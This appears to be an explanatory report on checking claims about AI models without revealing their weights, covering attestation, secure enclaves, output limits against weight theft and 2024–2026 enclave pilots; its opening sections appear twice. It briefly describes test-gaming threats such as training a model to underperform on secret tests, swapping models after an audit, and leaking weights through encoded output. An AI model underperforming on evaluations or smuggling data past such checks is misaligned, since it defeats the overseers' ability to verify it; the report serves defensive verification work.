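# Verifying claims about an AI model without disclosing its weights

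## What is claimed about a model, and why its weights stay secret

Verifying an AI model means checking a developer's or government's claims about which model it is running, how that model scores on a test, or what it serves to the public. The verifier is the outside party that does the checking, and may be an auditor, a regulator or another state. The model owner is the company or state that holds the model and makes the claim. Verification would be fairly simple if owners handed over their models, but they almost never do, so researchers have looked for ways to check claims without this. They have concentrated on four methods: hardware that shields a computation from the machine's operator, fingerprints of the model file, tests on the model's outputs, and cryptographic proofs.

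### Weights, hashes and signatures

A current AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well, and they are then stored in a file. Running the model on a new input is called inference. A program combines the input with the weights to produce an output, which a chatbot generates a word or part of a word at a time. Anyone with the file, the program and enough computing power can run the model for any purpose. Most customers have neither the file nor the program, so they send text to the owner's servers through an API, an interface for other people's software, and get text back.

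A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a quite different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string. The hash of a weight file, or weight hash, can therefore serve as a commitment, a published value that binds its publisher to hidden data. An owner who publishes the hash can keep the file secret but cannot later pass off another file as the original. Hashing hides the weights because nobody can guess billions of them. It would not hide a "yes" or "no", since anyone could hash both words and compare.

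A digital signature shows who vouches for a message. The signer keeps a private key, which is the only key that can produce a valid signature, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. A signed hash of the weights ties an owner to a file, but it is not evidence that the owner's servers run that file, because the owner could sign one file's hash and load another file. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes chips that address this problem. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which derives its own private key from them and uses that key to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. This procedure is called remote attestation.

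### Why owners and governments guard the weights

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the training cost of the most advanced commercial models as tens of millions of dollars. Copying the weight file costs almost nothing by comparison, and whoever copies it gets the full benefit of that spending. Owners also guard a model's internal layout, because algorithmic improvements halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, according to an estimate cited in the paper. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word are sensitive, since an outsider can work out some of the model's dimensions from them.

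Governments have a further reason to want weights kept secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can train a model to refuse requests for weapons advice and put filters around it, but a thief can run the weights without those safeguards. Capabilities can also be copied without stealing the weights. In September 2026 three US security agencies warned that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from leading American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms used distillation, which means capturing a model's outputs and training a different model on them (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). A verifier allowed unlimited questions could do the same, so a verification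 scheme has to limit the model's outputs as well as protect its weights.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from December 2026 that both companies are at or just below level three on the research institute RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. At that level a company can keep out criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. I think this is a reason to withhold the weights from a verifier, because a second organisation holding a copy would have weaknesses of its own and give the same hackers another place to steal them from.

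## What is claimed about a model, and why its weights stay secret

Verifying an AI model means checking a developer's or government's claims about which model it is running, how that model scores on a test, and what it serves to the public. The verifier is the outside party that does the checking, and may be an auditor, a regulator or another state. The model owner is the company or state that holds the model and makes the claims. Checking would be fairly simple if owners handed over their models, but they almost never do, so researchers have looked for ways to check claims while the model stays with its owner. They have concentrated on hardware that shields a computation from the machine's operator, fingerprints of the model file, tests on the model's outputs, and cryptographic proofs.

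### Weights, hashes and signatures

A current AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well, and they are then stored in a file. Running the model on a new input is called inference. A program combines the input with the weights to produce an output, which a chatbot generates one word fragment at a time. Anyone with the file, the program and enough computing power can run the model for any purpose. Most customers have neither the file nor the program, so they send text to the owner's servers through an API, an interface for other people's software, and get text back.

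A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a quite different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string. The hash of a weight file, or weight hash, can therefore serve as a commitment, a published value that binds its author to hidden data. An owner who publishes the hash can keep the file secret but cannot later pass off another file as the original. Hashing hides only data that outsiders cannot guess. Anyone could uncover a hashed "yes" or "no" by hashing both words and comparing, but nobody can guess billions of weights.

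A digital signature shows who vouches for a message. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. A signed hash of a model's weights ties the owner to a file, but it is no evidence that the owner's servers run that file, because the owner can sign one hash and load something else. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes chips that avoid this problem through remote attestation. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which derives its own private key from them and uses that key to sign a hash of the software it has loaded.

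### Why owners and governments guard the weights

Copying a weight file costs almost nothing compared with producing it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who copies the file gets the full benefit of that spending. Owners also guard a model's internal layout, because better algorithms are valuable. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Even the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word are sensitive, since an outsider can use them to work out some of the model's dimensions.

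Governments have a further reason to want weights kept secret. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for weapons advice and put filters around it, but a thief can run the weights without these safeguards, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A model's capabilities can also be copied without stealing its weights. In September 2026 three US security agencies warned that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from leading American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms used distillation, which means capturing a model's outputs and training a different model on them, as Townsend (2026) explains in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. A verifier allowed to ask unlimited questions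 could do the same, so a checking scheme has to limit the model's outputs as well as keep its weights secret.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report from December 2026 that both companies sit at or just below level three of five on a scale that the research institute RAND devised for the security of weights. At that level a company can keep out criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. Giving a verifier a copy would still add risk, because the same hackers could also try a second organisation with its own weaknesses.

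### Four claims about one model

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, agree that no model may be widely deployed unless it scores below a limit on a secret test of weapons knowledge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule as an illustration. When A's model M comes up for approval, A is the model owner and B is the verifier. The roles are reversed for B's models. Both states know the limit and the subjects the test covers, but only the verifier knows the prompts, since A could otherwise train M to pass the test. To show that it is keeping the agreement, A has to support four claims, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

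The identity claim is that the system under examination is M. A match between the weight hash that A registered earlier and the hash of the file now in memory would count as evidence, provided that B does not have to rely on A's word for what is in memory. Recomputation, in which B runs the same inputs on a trusted copy and compares the results, would also count, as would a characteristic pattern in the outputs. Besides the weights, hidden instructions, filters and the procedure for picking each word affect what a user sees, so the two states would have to settle whether "M" means the file alone or the file together with that software.

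The property claim is that M scores below the limit. B needs evidence that M, and no other model, answered B's own prompts and that the agreed scoring code produced the number. The property claim always includes an identity claim, because testing the wrong model would not support a claim about M. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, evaluators who want to know the most a model can do ask for a version without trained-in refusals. That version is a different file, with a different hash, from the one the public will use, so B would also need some evidence of how the two files are related.

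The deployment claim is that M is the model users are served. Bucknall and colleagues warn that the qualities that make a system sell can differ from those that make it do well in an audit, which gives an owner a motive to swap versions between the test and the release. State A might submit a weak model and serve a strong one. The test cannot detect a later swap, so the evidence has to come either from the machines that answer the public, for as long as they do so, or from samples of the answers that ordinary users receive.

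The last claim, completeness, is that no other model is in wide use. Examining M, however thoroughly, does not support this claim, because it is about other models. B would have to learn where A's AI chips are and whether the work A has reported accounts for the chips' time. Testing the products A offers to the public is not enough either. Baker and colleagues observe that such checks miss large deployments that are not offered to the public, such as a disinformation operation or a campaign of cyberattacks.

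### The evaluator's secrets

The test needs protecting as well as the weights, because it stops working once the other side has seen it. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of test questions leaking into the training of roughly half of 31 models, and a 2026 study in which such leaks inflated scores, more so in larger models. Under the rule between A and B, an accidental leak would hurt A by making M look more knowledgeable about weapons than it is, but a deliberate one would help A, because a developer could train its model to underperform on those specific tasks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure devices attached to AI chips, gives this as a reason to hide test content. The prompts may also be dangerous in themselves, and B would probably not want to show A what its weapons experts think worth asking.

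Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk of AI developers cheating on tests to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars used steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise the official test, and ran the emission controls properly only during it. The researchers add that an AI developer would not need such software, because developers usually know when a test is taking place and control the system throughout.

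They also define the problem formally. Let Pₒ be the information that the owner wants to keep private and Rₒ the information it requires from the evaluator, and let Pₑ and Rₑ be the same for the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if Pₒ overlaps with Rₑ or Pₑ overlaps with Rₒ, and the problem is mutual if both pairs overlap. "Information" covers files, procedures and assurances. The first overlap can include weights, internal signals and training data. The second is less obvious, because the owner has no real need to read the evaluator's prompts. It needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds and handling secrets safely, and the simplest way to get that is to watch the test, which exposes the prompts. If the owner can be sure by other means that only a pass or a fail will leave the test, it has much less reason to watch.

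Bucknall and colleagues therefore argue that external evaluation of secret models cannot be effective unless it protects both sides, and that the usual arrangements neglect the evaluator. They consider two objections. The first is that evaluators need scrutiny too, which keeping their tests secret prevents. They answer that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators without publishing their tests. The second is that owners know their models best and could help to test them better. After an outside audit of its own model, Anthropic judged that it could have helped the auditors more had it known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept this drawback and would make up for it by giving evaluators deeper access to the model. The second objection has little force between A and B anyway, since an owner that passes by scoring low has no motive to help anyone draw out M's knowledge.

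### API access, visits and copies

Most outside evaluators work through the owner's API. Their prompts reach the owner's servers in plain text, so they have to trust the owner's promise not to keep the prompts and its claim about which model is answering. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

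Evaluators get more access when they work on site. Brundage and colleagues describe company-controlled laptops and "clean rooms" like those in which the parties to a merger inspect each other's books. In such an audit, the evaluator may get grey-box access, meaning some of the model's internal signals without a copy of the weights. Beers and Toner (2025) find in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that these arrangements are hard to scale because they typically require long legal agreements, a secure facility or tight limits on the questions. They protect the owner well, but the prompts still run on the owner's hardware.

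If the owner instead gives the evaluator a copy of the model, the evaluator can test in private and know exactly which file it is testing, but the owner has to trust the evaluator with the weights. Owners sometimes let evaluators they have close ties with work directly on the weights, though Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an owner gave an outsider a readable copy of frontier weights to protect a benchmark. A trusted go-between who sees both secrets would solve the problem in principle. Bucknall and colleagues list this option but expect owners to resist giving up control, and it is hard to think of an institution that both sides would accept. This has led to interest in secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated parts of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Since 2024, a few pilots have brought model and prompts together in such enclaves.

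### The claims inside an agreement

Baker and colleagues start from declarations. Each side confidentially reports its large data centres and what it runs on them, and verification then has four subgoals:

- 1.A: the declared training runs and outputs came about as reported.
- 1.B: the declared models, data and code have the required properties.
- 2.A: the known data centres are doing no large undeclared work.
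- 2.B: there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Identity and deployment fall under 1.A, and the property claim falls under 1.B. Completeness requires both 2.A and 2.B. The framework covers activity on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months, so it doesn't cover a small, secret use of a forbidden model. The agreement between A and B is within the framework's scope because it concerns wide deployment.

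Baker and colleagues reason that a cheat will choose the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the chance of detection for the whole regime is roughly the chance for that subgoal. Suppose B would catch a violation of 1.A, 1.B or 2.A 95% of the time, but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time. The regime would then catch a careful cheat about 30% of the time, and a better test of M would not raise that figure. The rule is approximate because a cheat could also spread small violations over several subgoals. Most methods for checking a model without seeing its weights serve 1.A and 1.B, which limits what even a perfect version of them could do for a treaty.

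Verification is also limited by how hard a company tries to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies by how much deception they can withstand. A first-level audit takes a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and the auditors largely accept the company's statements. A second-level audit takes months, and the auditors use statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the deployed one. They still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them, and they would miss a "shadow" system or an undisclosed training run. Only the fourth level, "treaty-grade", is meant to hold against well-resourced actors who take every chance to cheat. It involves unannounced inspections and destructive testing of sample chips. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged it infeasible for the time being, but possible perhaps by late 2027 with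 heavy investment.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the adversary is a state. They name three difficulties in testing another country's model: getting the right model, keeping the process secure for both parties, and making sure the test measures what it should. They doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, but think that physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology. An auditor who catches a company lying can turn to the courts and the police, but state A has its own courts and police, owns or controls the building where M runs, and can pressure any engineer who considers talking to B.

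## How an evaluation runs inside a secure enclave

Chipmakers designed secure enclaves so that people could rent computers from a cloud company without the company reading their data or passing off another program's results as theirs. An evaluation needs the same protection between two users of one machine. Trask and colleagues use a classic puzzle to explain how an enclave can provide it. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, outputs the name of the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check that the enclave is running this program and no other before they send their balances. In the agreement between states A and B, A would send the weights of model M, B would send its weapons prompts, and the program would run M on the prompts and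 output a score. Neither state can look inside the machine, so they would have to check the program using signatures and hashes.

### The chip's key and the signed report

At the factory, the manufacturer gives each processor the secret numbers from which its private key is derived. It publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. This check is unreliable if the secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk, so an operator who copied the memory or the disk would get scrambled data.

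As the enclave starts, each layer of software, from the firmware through the operating system to the application, hashes the next before handing over control. These hashes are called measurements. Together with the chips, the layers make up the trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the enclave's guarantees to hold. A flaw in any layer can undo the protection, and so can a genuine layer that has functions it shouldn't. Trask and colleagues describe an enclave that runs a remote-login service with its firewall off, where an administrator could log in and change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash. Operating systems for enclaves therefore leave out remote login, along with support for a keyboard, mouse and screen.

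Intel's TDX, which runs a whole virtual computer as an enclave, signs measurements in two stages. The processor gathers the measurements into a report and adds an authentication code computed with a key that no software can read. A small separate enclave then checks that code and signs the report with a key that traces back to Intel. The application can add its own data before signing. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a system for attesting facts about language models, uses this space for the name of the operation and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* (Asokan) suggests thinking of the signed report as a certificate that some data came from software with a certain hash.

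Before sending any prompts, B generates a random number and asks the enclave to include it in the report. Without that number, A could replay an old report from an enclave that it had since altered or shut down. The enclave also generates a new key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the report. B uses this key to set up an encrypted channel that only the enclave it has checked can read. Otherwise A could show B a valid report from one machine and collect B's prompts on another.

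Large models run on AI chips, or GPUs, which have their own memory outside the processor's enclave. Nvidia's H100 and some newer GPUs therefore have a confidential mode, in which the GPU issues a signed statement of its firmware and settings. The processor and GPU agree on session keys as the enclave starts, then encrypt all traffic between them. The software in the enclave attaches the GPU's statement to its own evidence. If A had fitted an ordinary GPU, the statement would be missing and B would refuse to continue. B now has to trust two manufacturers, typically Intel or AMD for the processor and Nvidia for the GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues modelled their reporting protocol in Tamarin, a tool for proving that a cryptographic protocol resists attack, and completed the proof. They assumed sound chips and left out physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through traces such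 as a program's timing.

### What the verifier compares the report with

A report is useful only if B knows what the measurements should be. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a confidential service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft publishes a policy for the service that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it, and the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a user's text). B would compare the report with a similar list, check that its signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate, and check that it contains the random number B supplied. B would send its prompts only if every check passed. A would make the same checks before sending the weights, since B may have started the enclave.

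If A wrote the list, B would learn from a match only that the enclave is running the file A intended. B needs to connect each hash to source code it can read. Ordinary compiling prevents this, because a compiler may record the time or the order in which it read the files, and so produce a slightly different program, with a different hash, on every run. Reproducible builds remove these differences, so the same source always gives a bit-for-bit identical program. B can then read the public source, compile it, and compare the hash of the result with the one on the list, or have someone it trusts do this. As Trask and colleagues point out, all honest rebuilders get the same values, so a single one who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a swapped program.

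Intel and AMD keep the code for the processor's lowest layers closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues think this is tolerable. B already relies on the manufacturer to vouch for the signatures, and the signing key depends on the firmware's version, so B can reject versions that are too old. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so an operator cannot give one victim a special version. This reasoning assumes that the manufacturer is not helping the operator, which rival states may not accept. Higher layers can also be a problem. In the 2026 run on Google's Gemini model, the operating system's source was open, but outsiders could not reproduce its builds because the build process takes private signing keys as inputs.

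A report made at launch also leaves out anything loaded later. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. A launch report cannot show that, halfway through training, a participant skipped the step that removes personal information. The paper's system issues a signed record for each processing step, linking the hashes of the input, code and output, and it slows training by less than 12%. An evaluation needs a smaller version of this record. The program in the enclave has to hash M's weights and B's prompts as it loads them, then put both hashes and the score in a final report.

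### Approving code that neither side may read

In the procedure that Trask and colleagues propose, one party rents and starts the enclave, which gives it no extra power except to switch the enclave off. Both parties check the enclave's attestation report. Each can first upload a mock model or mock test so that the other can check that its code will work with it. The parties then send the real weights, prompts and code directly to the enclave through encrypted channels. PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, lets each party review the other's code and runs nothing until both have approved.

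The millionaires could read the whole program. A and B probably could not, because A's inference code contains trade secrets and B's scoring code may reveal what its experts are looking for. But a program that the other side has not read might copy that side's data out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues address this by noting that even a secret program consists of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that are not secret. Open-source libraries such as PyTorch supply these operations and keep local arithmetic separate from anything that uses the network. A may therefore black out parts of its code, as long as those parts call only operations on an agreed allow-list, none of which can send data out of the enclave or write it somewhere that would let it leave. A tool called syft-restrict checks this and attests to the result, and B reads everything that A has not blacked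 out. B can black out parts of its own code on the same terms. *In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* had already proposed checking a hidden program against the data owner's privacy rules without exposing its code.

An allow-list controls where data can go, but it does not show that the hidden code runs M faithfully. A could use permitted arithmetic to degrade M's chemistry answers, or load the right weights and ignore some of them. Either change would lower a score that A wants to be low, and the weight hash would still match. B should insist on reading all the code between the weights and the answers, even if A hides other parts. The method also requires the owner to write the hidden parts entirely in listed operations. Google did not manage this for the Gemini run, and the evaluators accepted some code they could neither read nor check against a list.

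Once both parties have approved the code, the enclave runs it and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed at the start. Then the enclave shuts down and the processor destroys the memory key, so anything left in memory becomes unreadable.

### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) at the University of Cambridge built a version of this procedure and published its timings and costs in *Attestable Audits*. Their version has three steps, each carried out in a fresh enclave.

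1. **Preparation (optional).** The enclave takes the owner's full model and produces a compressed copy that stores each weight in fewer bits. It signs a report that ties the hash of the copy to the hash of the original.
2. **Audit.** The owner and the auditor each check the enclave's report and use the public key in it to agree on a secret key of their own with the enclave. The owner sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends its encrypted test and scoring code. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which it cannot tamper with the rest of the enclave. It then publishes one overall result, with a report that binds the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and shuts down.
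3. **Use.** Another enclave serves the model to the public, after checking that its hash matches the audited one.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with CPU cores and no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public Meta model with 8 billion weights, after compressing it to 4 bits per weight. They ran it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (prompts that may draw out offensive text). For comparison, they ran the same compressed model without an enclave, on four and on eight cores, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

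| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself reduced speed by only about a tenth. The run was a hundred times slower than on the GPU because the language model ran on ordinary processor cores. It cost twice as much as the run without an enclave because it used a larger rented machine and left half the cores idle. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this ratio matches their four-core run without an enclave. At their prices, the enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

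The scores matter more than the prices for a rule like the one between A and B. The three runs of the compressed model differ by up to four points, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how the model picks words. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is a little over two points, so a limit would need a margin around it. The compressed copy also scored seven points below the 16-bit version in the enclave. If the limit were 55%, the compressed copy would pass and the 16-bit version would fail. The signed report from the preparation step would not correct this, because it shows only that one file came from the other, not whether the two are equally capable.

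Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They could not audit large models that need several GPUs, because confidential computing did not support this when they wrote. The parties have to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. The parties could run the audit on several makers' enclaves and choose later which report to believe, but each enclave would hold a copy of the secrets, so breaking one would be enough to leak them. The published protocol also leaves out protection against replayed messages, which a working system would need.

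Schnabl and colleagues expected confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. On an H100 with Intel's TDX, Chantasantitam and colleagues ran 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B through MMLU in 7.93 minutes with hashing and signed reports and 7.73 minutes without them, a difference of about 2.5%. The difference rose to about 11% when the test stayed on disk and the enclave hashed each question as it read it. Both comparisons start from a machine already running as an enclave, so they leave out the enclave's own overhead, which Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia's estimate, put at under 5%. So for a model that fits on one GPU, speed is no longer a good reason to refuse an enclave test.

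### Attested claims about accuracy and training data

A model's owner can use the same machinery to support claims without an outside evaluator. Companies already publish "model cards", which list a model's accuracy, training data and intended uses, but readers have to take them on trust. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs the relevant calculation inside an enclave and signs the result. An accuracy report contains the score and hashes of the model and test set. A training report ties the finished model to its data, architecture and settings. Another report gives the make-up of a dataset, such as its ratio of men to women, without releasing the records.

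Duddu and colleagues used Intel's older SGX enclaves and small models with fewer than 15 million weights. Signed accuracy reports added at most 0.35% to the running time, and signed reports on a dataset's make-up added at most about 2%. For one training run of roughly 59 hours, the report added about an eighth of a second. The added time was much larger relative to the work for single predictions. The smallest model took under a millisecond to load and answer, and producing a signed report for the answer added almost 30 milliseconds. Duddu and colleagues suggest that the enclave create a signing key, have the hardware certify it once, and sign every later answer with it, which cut the added time to about 0.9 milliseconds.

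For A and B, the most useful report of this kind may be the one Chantasantitam and colleagues added for language models, which covers fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). If A ran M's refusal training in an enclave, the report would tie the hash of the version without refusals, which B would test, to the hash of the public version and to the data used in that training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the hashing and reporting added between 0.2% and 1.4% to the training time. A would have to plan to do the training in an enclave, because a report cannot cover training already done elsewhere.

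An attested calculation can still be flawed. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differentially private training, which adds noise so that a model reveals little about any one person in its data. A report can show that the training code ran, but if the code has a bug, the privacy guarantee fails without any change in the report. A report on accuracy doesn't show whether the test set was good, so Duddu and colleagues propose that a trusted body certify test sets separately.

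### What the released result can carry

An enclave keeps its memory secret, but it has to release the evaluation's result. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts restricted input and output channels as one of the main technical elements of confidential computing for AI, alongside memory encryption and attestation. B's code might leak the owner's weights by writing pieces of them into the supposed answers. B could disguise these pieces as ordinary text by encoding data in the choice of words. An allow-list of output channels is little help, because the code that produces the result must be able to write to one of them.

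The owner's best protection is the size of the weights file, because no attack can take more data than leaves the building. Greenblatt (2024), in *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, observed that model weights, unlike emails or source code, are so large that a cap on outgoing data might protect them even from an attacker who controls the servers.

Suppose M's weight file is 744 GB and each evaluation releases 20 MB of text, enough for 10,000 answers of 2,000 characters each. Moving all 744 GB out of the enclave would take 744,000 ÷ 20 = 37,200 evaluations, or about a century at one a day.

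This is an upper estimate, since a thief would compress the weights first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights about 16-fold and, after some retraining, lost 1.6% of its MMLU accuracy. They think 100-fold compression is possible for larger models, though their evidence is mainly how closely they could reconstruct such models' weights. If the 744 GB file stores 16 bits per weight, 16-fold compression reduces the number of evaluations to about 2,300, and 100-fold compression to about 370. A state could conceivably run 370 evaluations, so the agreement would have to limit their number as well as their size.

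Checking the text before release would make theft much slower. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a check based on the fact that a language model picks its words with a random number generator. A trusted computer that knows the starting number can run the model again and see whether each word is one the model would have picked. The match is never perfect, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different runs, and a thief can hide data in the mismatches the check has to allow. For a model with 30 billion weights, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with fewer than 1% false alarms. In the example, at most 100 KB of each 20 MB could be stolen data, and even with 16-fold compression the theft would take 465,000 evaluations. The method was designed to protect a company's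 servers from intruders, so using it in an evaluation would mean running the check inside the enclave before release. The check would not catch a model trained to recite its own weights.

A cap on output size does little to protect small secrets. The number of layers in M would fit in a single byte. B's test might take up less than a megabyte, and M's answers would reveal most of the questions, so B cannot let A have the transcripts. The natural arrangement is for B to receive the text and A to receive only the score. PySyft has a built-in rule that lets a piece of code run only once, and OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* shows how to extend it to a fixed number of runs. Users who want to release only totals have to write that rule themselves.

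Tight output limits make results harder for the evaluator to interpret. In the Cambridge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, but the scoring program could not read some of its answers because of their format. Without those answers, the score was 57.4%. An evaluator who received only the first score would not know that formatting had lowered it by six points. Under the agreement between A and B, that mistake would favour A. The limits restrict grey-box access even more. In a model that represents each token as 4,096 two-byte numbers, the internal signals from one layer take up about 8 KB per token, so 20 MB would hold the signals for about five 500-token answers, compared with the text of 10,000 such answers.

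Evaluators can partly make up for the enclave's restrictions. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary language compresses far better than weights do, so compressing transcripts before they leave the enclave could give B the same text under a lower cap. B can also analyse M's internal signals inside the enclave and take out only the findings, but it must write the analysis beforehand and get A's approval. If one of M's answers surprises B's experts, they cannot ask a follow-up question until A agrees to another run.

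## What the enclave pilots of 2024 to 2026 ran and found

Separate organisations have tried this procedure on each other only a few times. The first trial involved nothing secret. A later one ran a very large model whose weights were already public. Only the trial that Google joined in August 2026 used a secret model and secret prompts, and that model was small enough to run on a single chip. For states A and B, what the participants had to take on trust matters at least as much as the speeds and costs.

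### A rehearsal with stand-ins

In 2024 OpenMined ran an evaluation with staff from the AI developer Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had released to the public in 2019, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. These were good enough stand-ins for real secrets because the aim was to find out whether two organisations with different ideas of what is confidential could agree on a computation and then enforce the agreement. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, call the evaluation the first practical test, to their knowledge, of Nvidia's H100 enclaves for an evaluation across two organisations.

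Each organisation ran PySyft on its own small cluster of machines. The enclave ran on an AMD processor and an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against mock versions of the assets and submitted it with rules about which inputs it could use, when it could run and who would receive its output. Both organisations had to approve the code, and each had to open its firewall to the other.

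The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Participants spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the files to transfer, the model to run and the result to come back, and the other 96% writing and approving the code. Trask and colleagues attribute the wait to immature software and regard the half-hour of negotiation as the main finding. Half an hour is a long time for five questions, and they do not say how much work it took to set up the clusters beforehand.

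Participants complained that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted a simple indicator like a web browser's padlock icon, which stands in for a chain of certificates that few people read. A commercial auditor might accept such an indicator, but rival states would first have to agree on who controls it, so A and B would probably keep the slower, detailed process.

The participants relied on Microsoft and Nvidia to check the enclave's evidence. Anyone could run a checking service, but the others would then have to trust whoever ran it. The researcher could also see GPT-2's whole architecture. This did no harm because GPT-2 is public, but it would have exposed trade secrets if the model had been one of Anthropic's own. Trask and colleagues were still working on a way to hide the architecture. They also warned that in a larger cluster the timing of messages between chips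 might leak information about the model.

Another OpenMined project used PySyft with no enclave mentioned, and it shows what the hardware adds. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, hosted a private training dataset of more than 200,000 documents. An outside evaluator wrote a keyword search for three fairly harmless microbes that stood in for dangerous ones. EleutherAI approved the search, inspected the roughly 60 documents it flagged, and released only a summary. The search worked well for the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, with 79% of the flagged documents relevant and 79% of the relevant documents found, but for the respiratory virus RSV only 11% of the flagged documents were relevant. The team could calculate these rates because it knew which documents to expect, which an evaluator facing a truly hidden dataset would not. The evaluator also had to take EleutherAI's word that the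 search ran as written and on the promised data, a problem the two organisations left to future work. B could not accept a result from A on those terms, even after a careful review of the code.

### A model too large for one chip

GPT-2 takes up only a small fraction of an H100's memory, but the largest models need several chips, and Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that the chips' protection still covered only one chip at a time.

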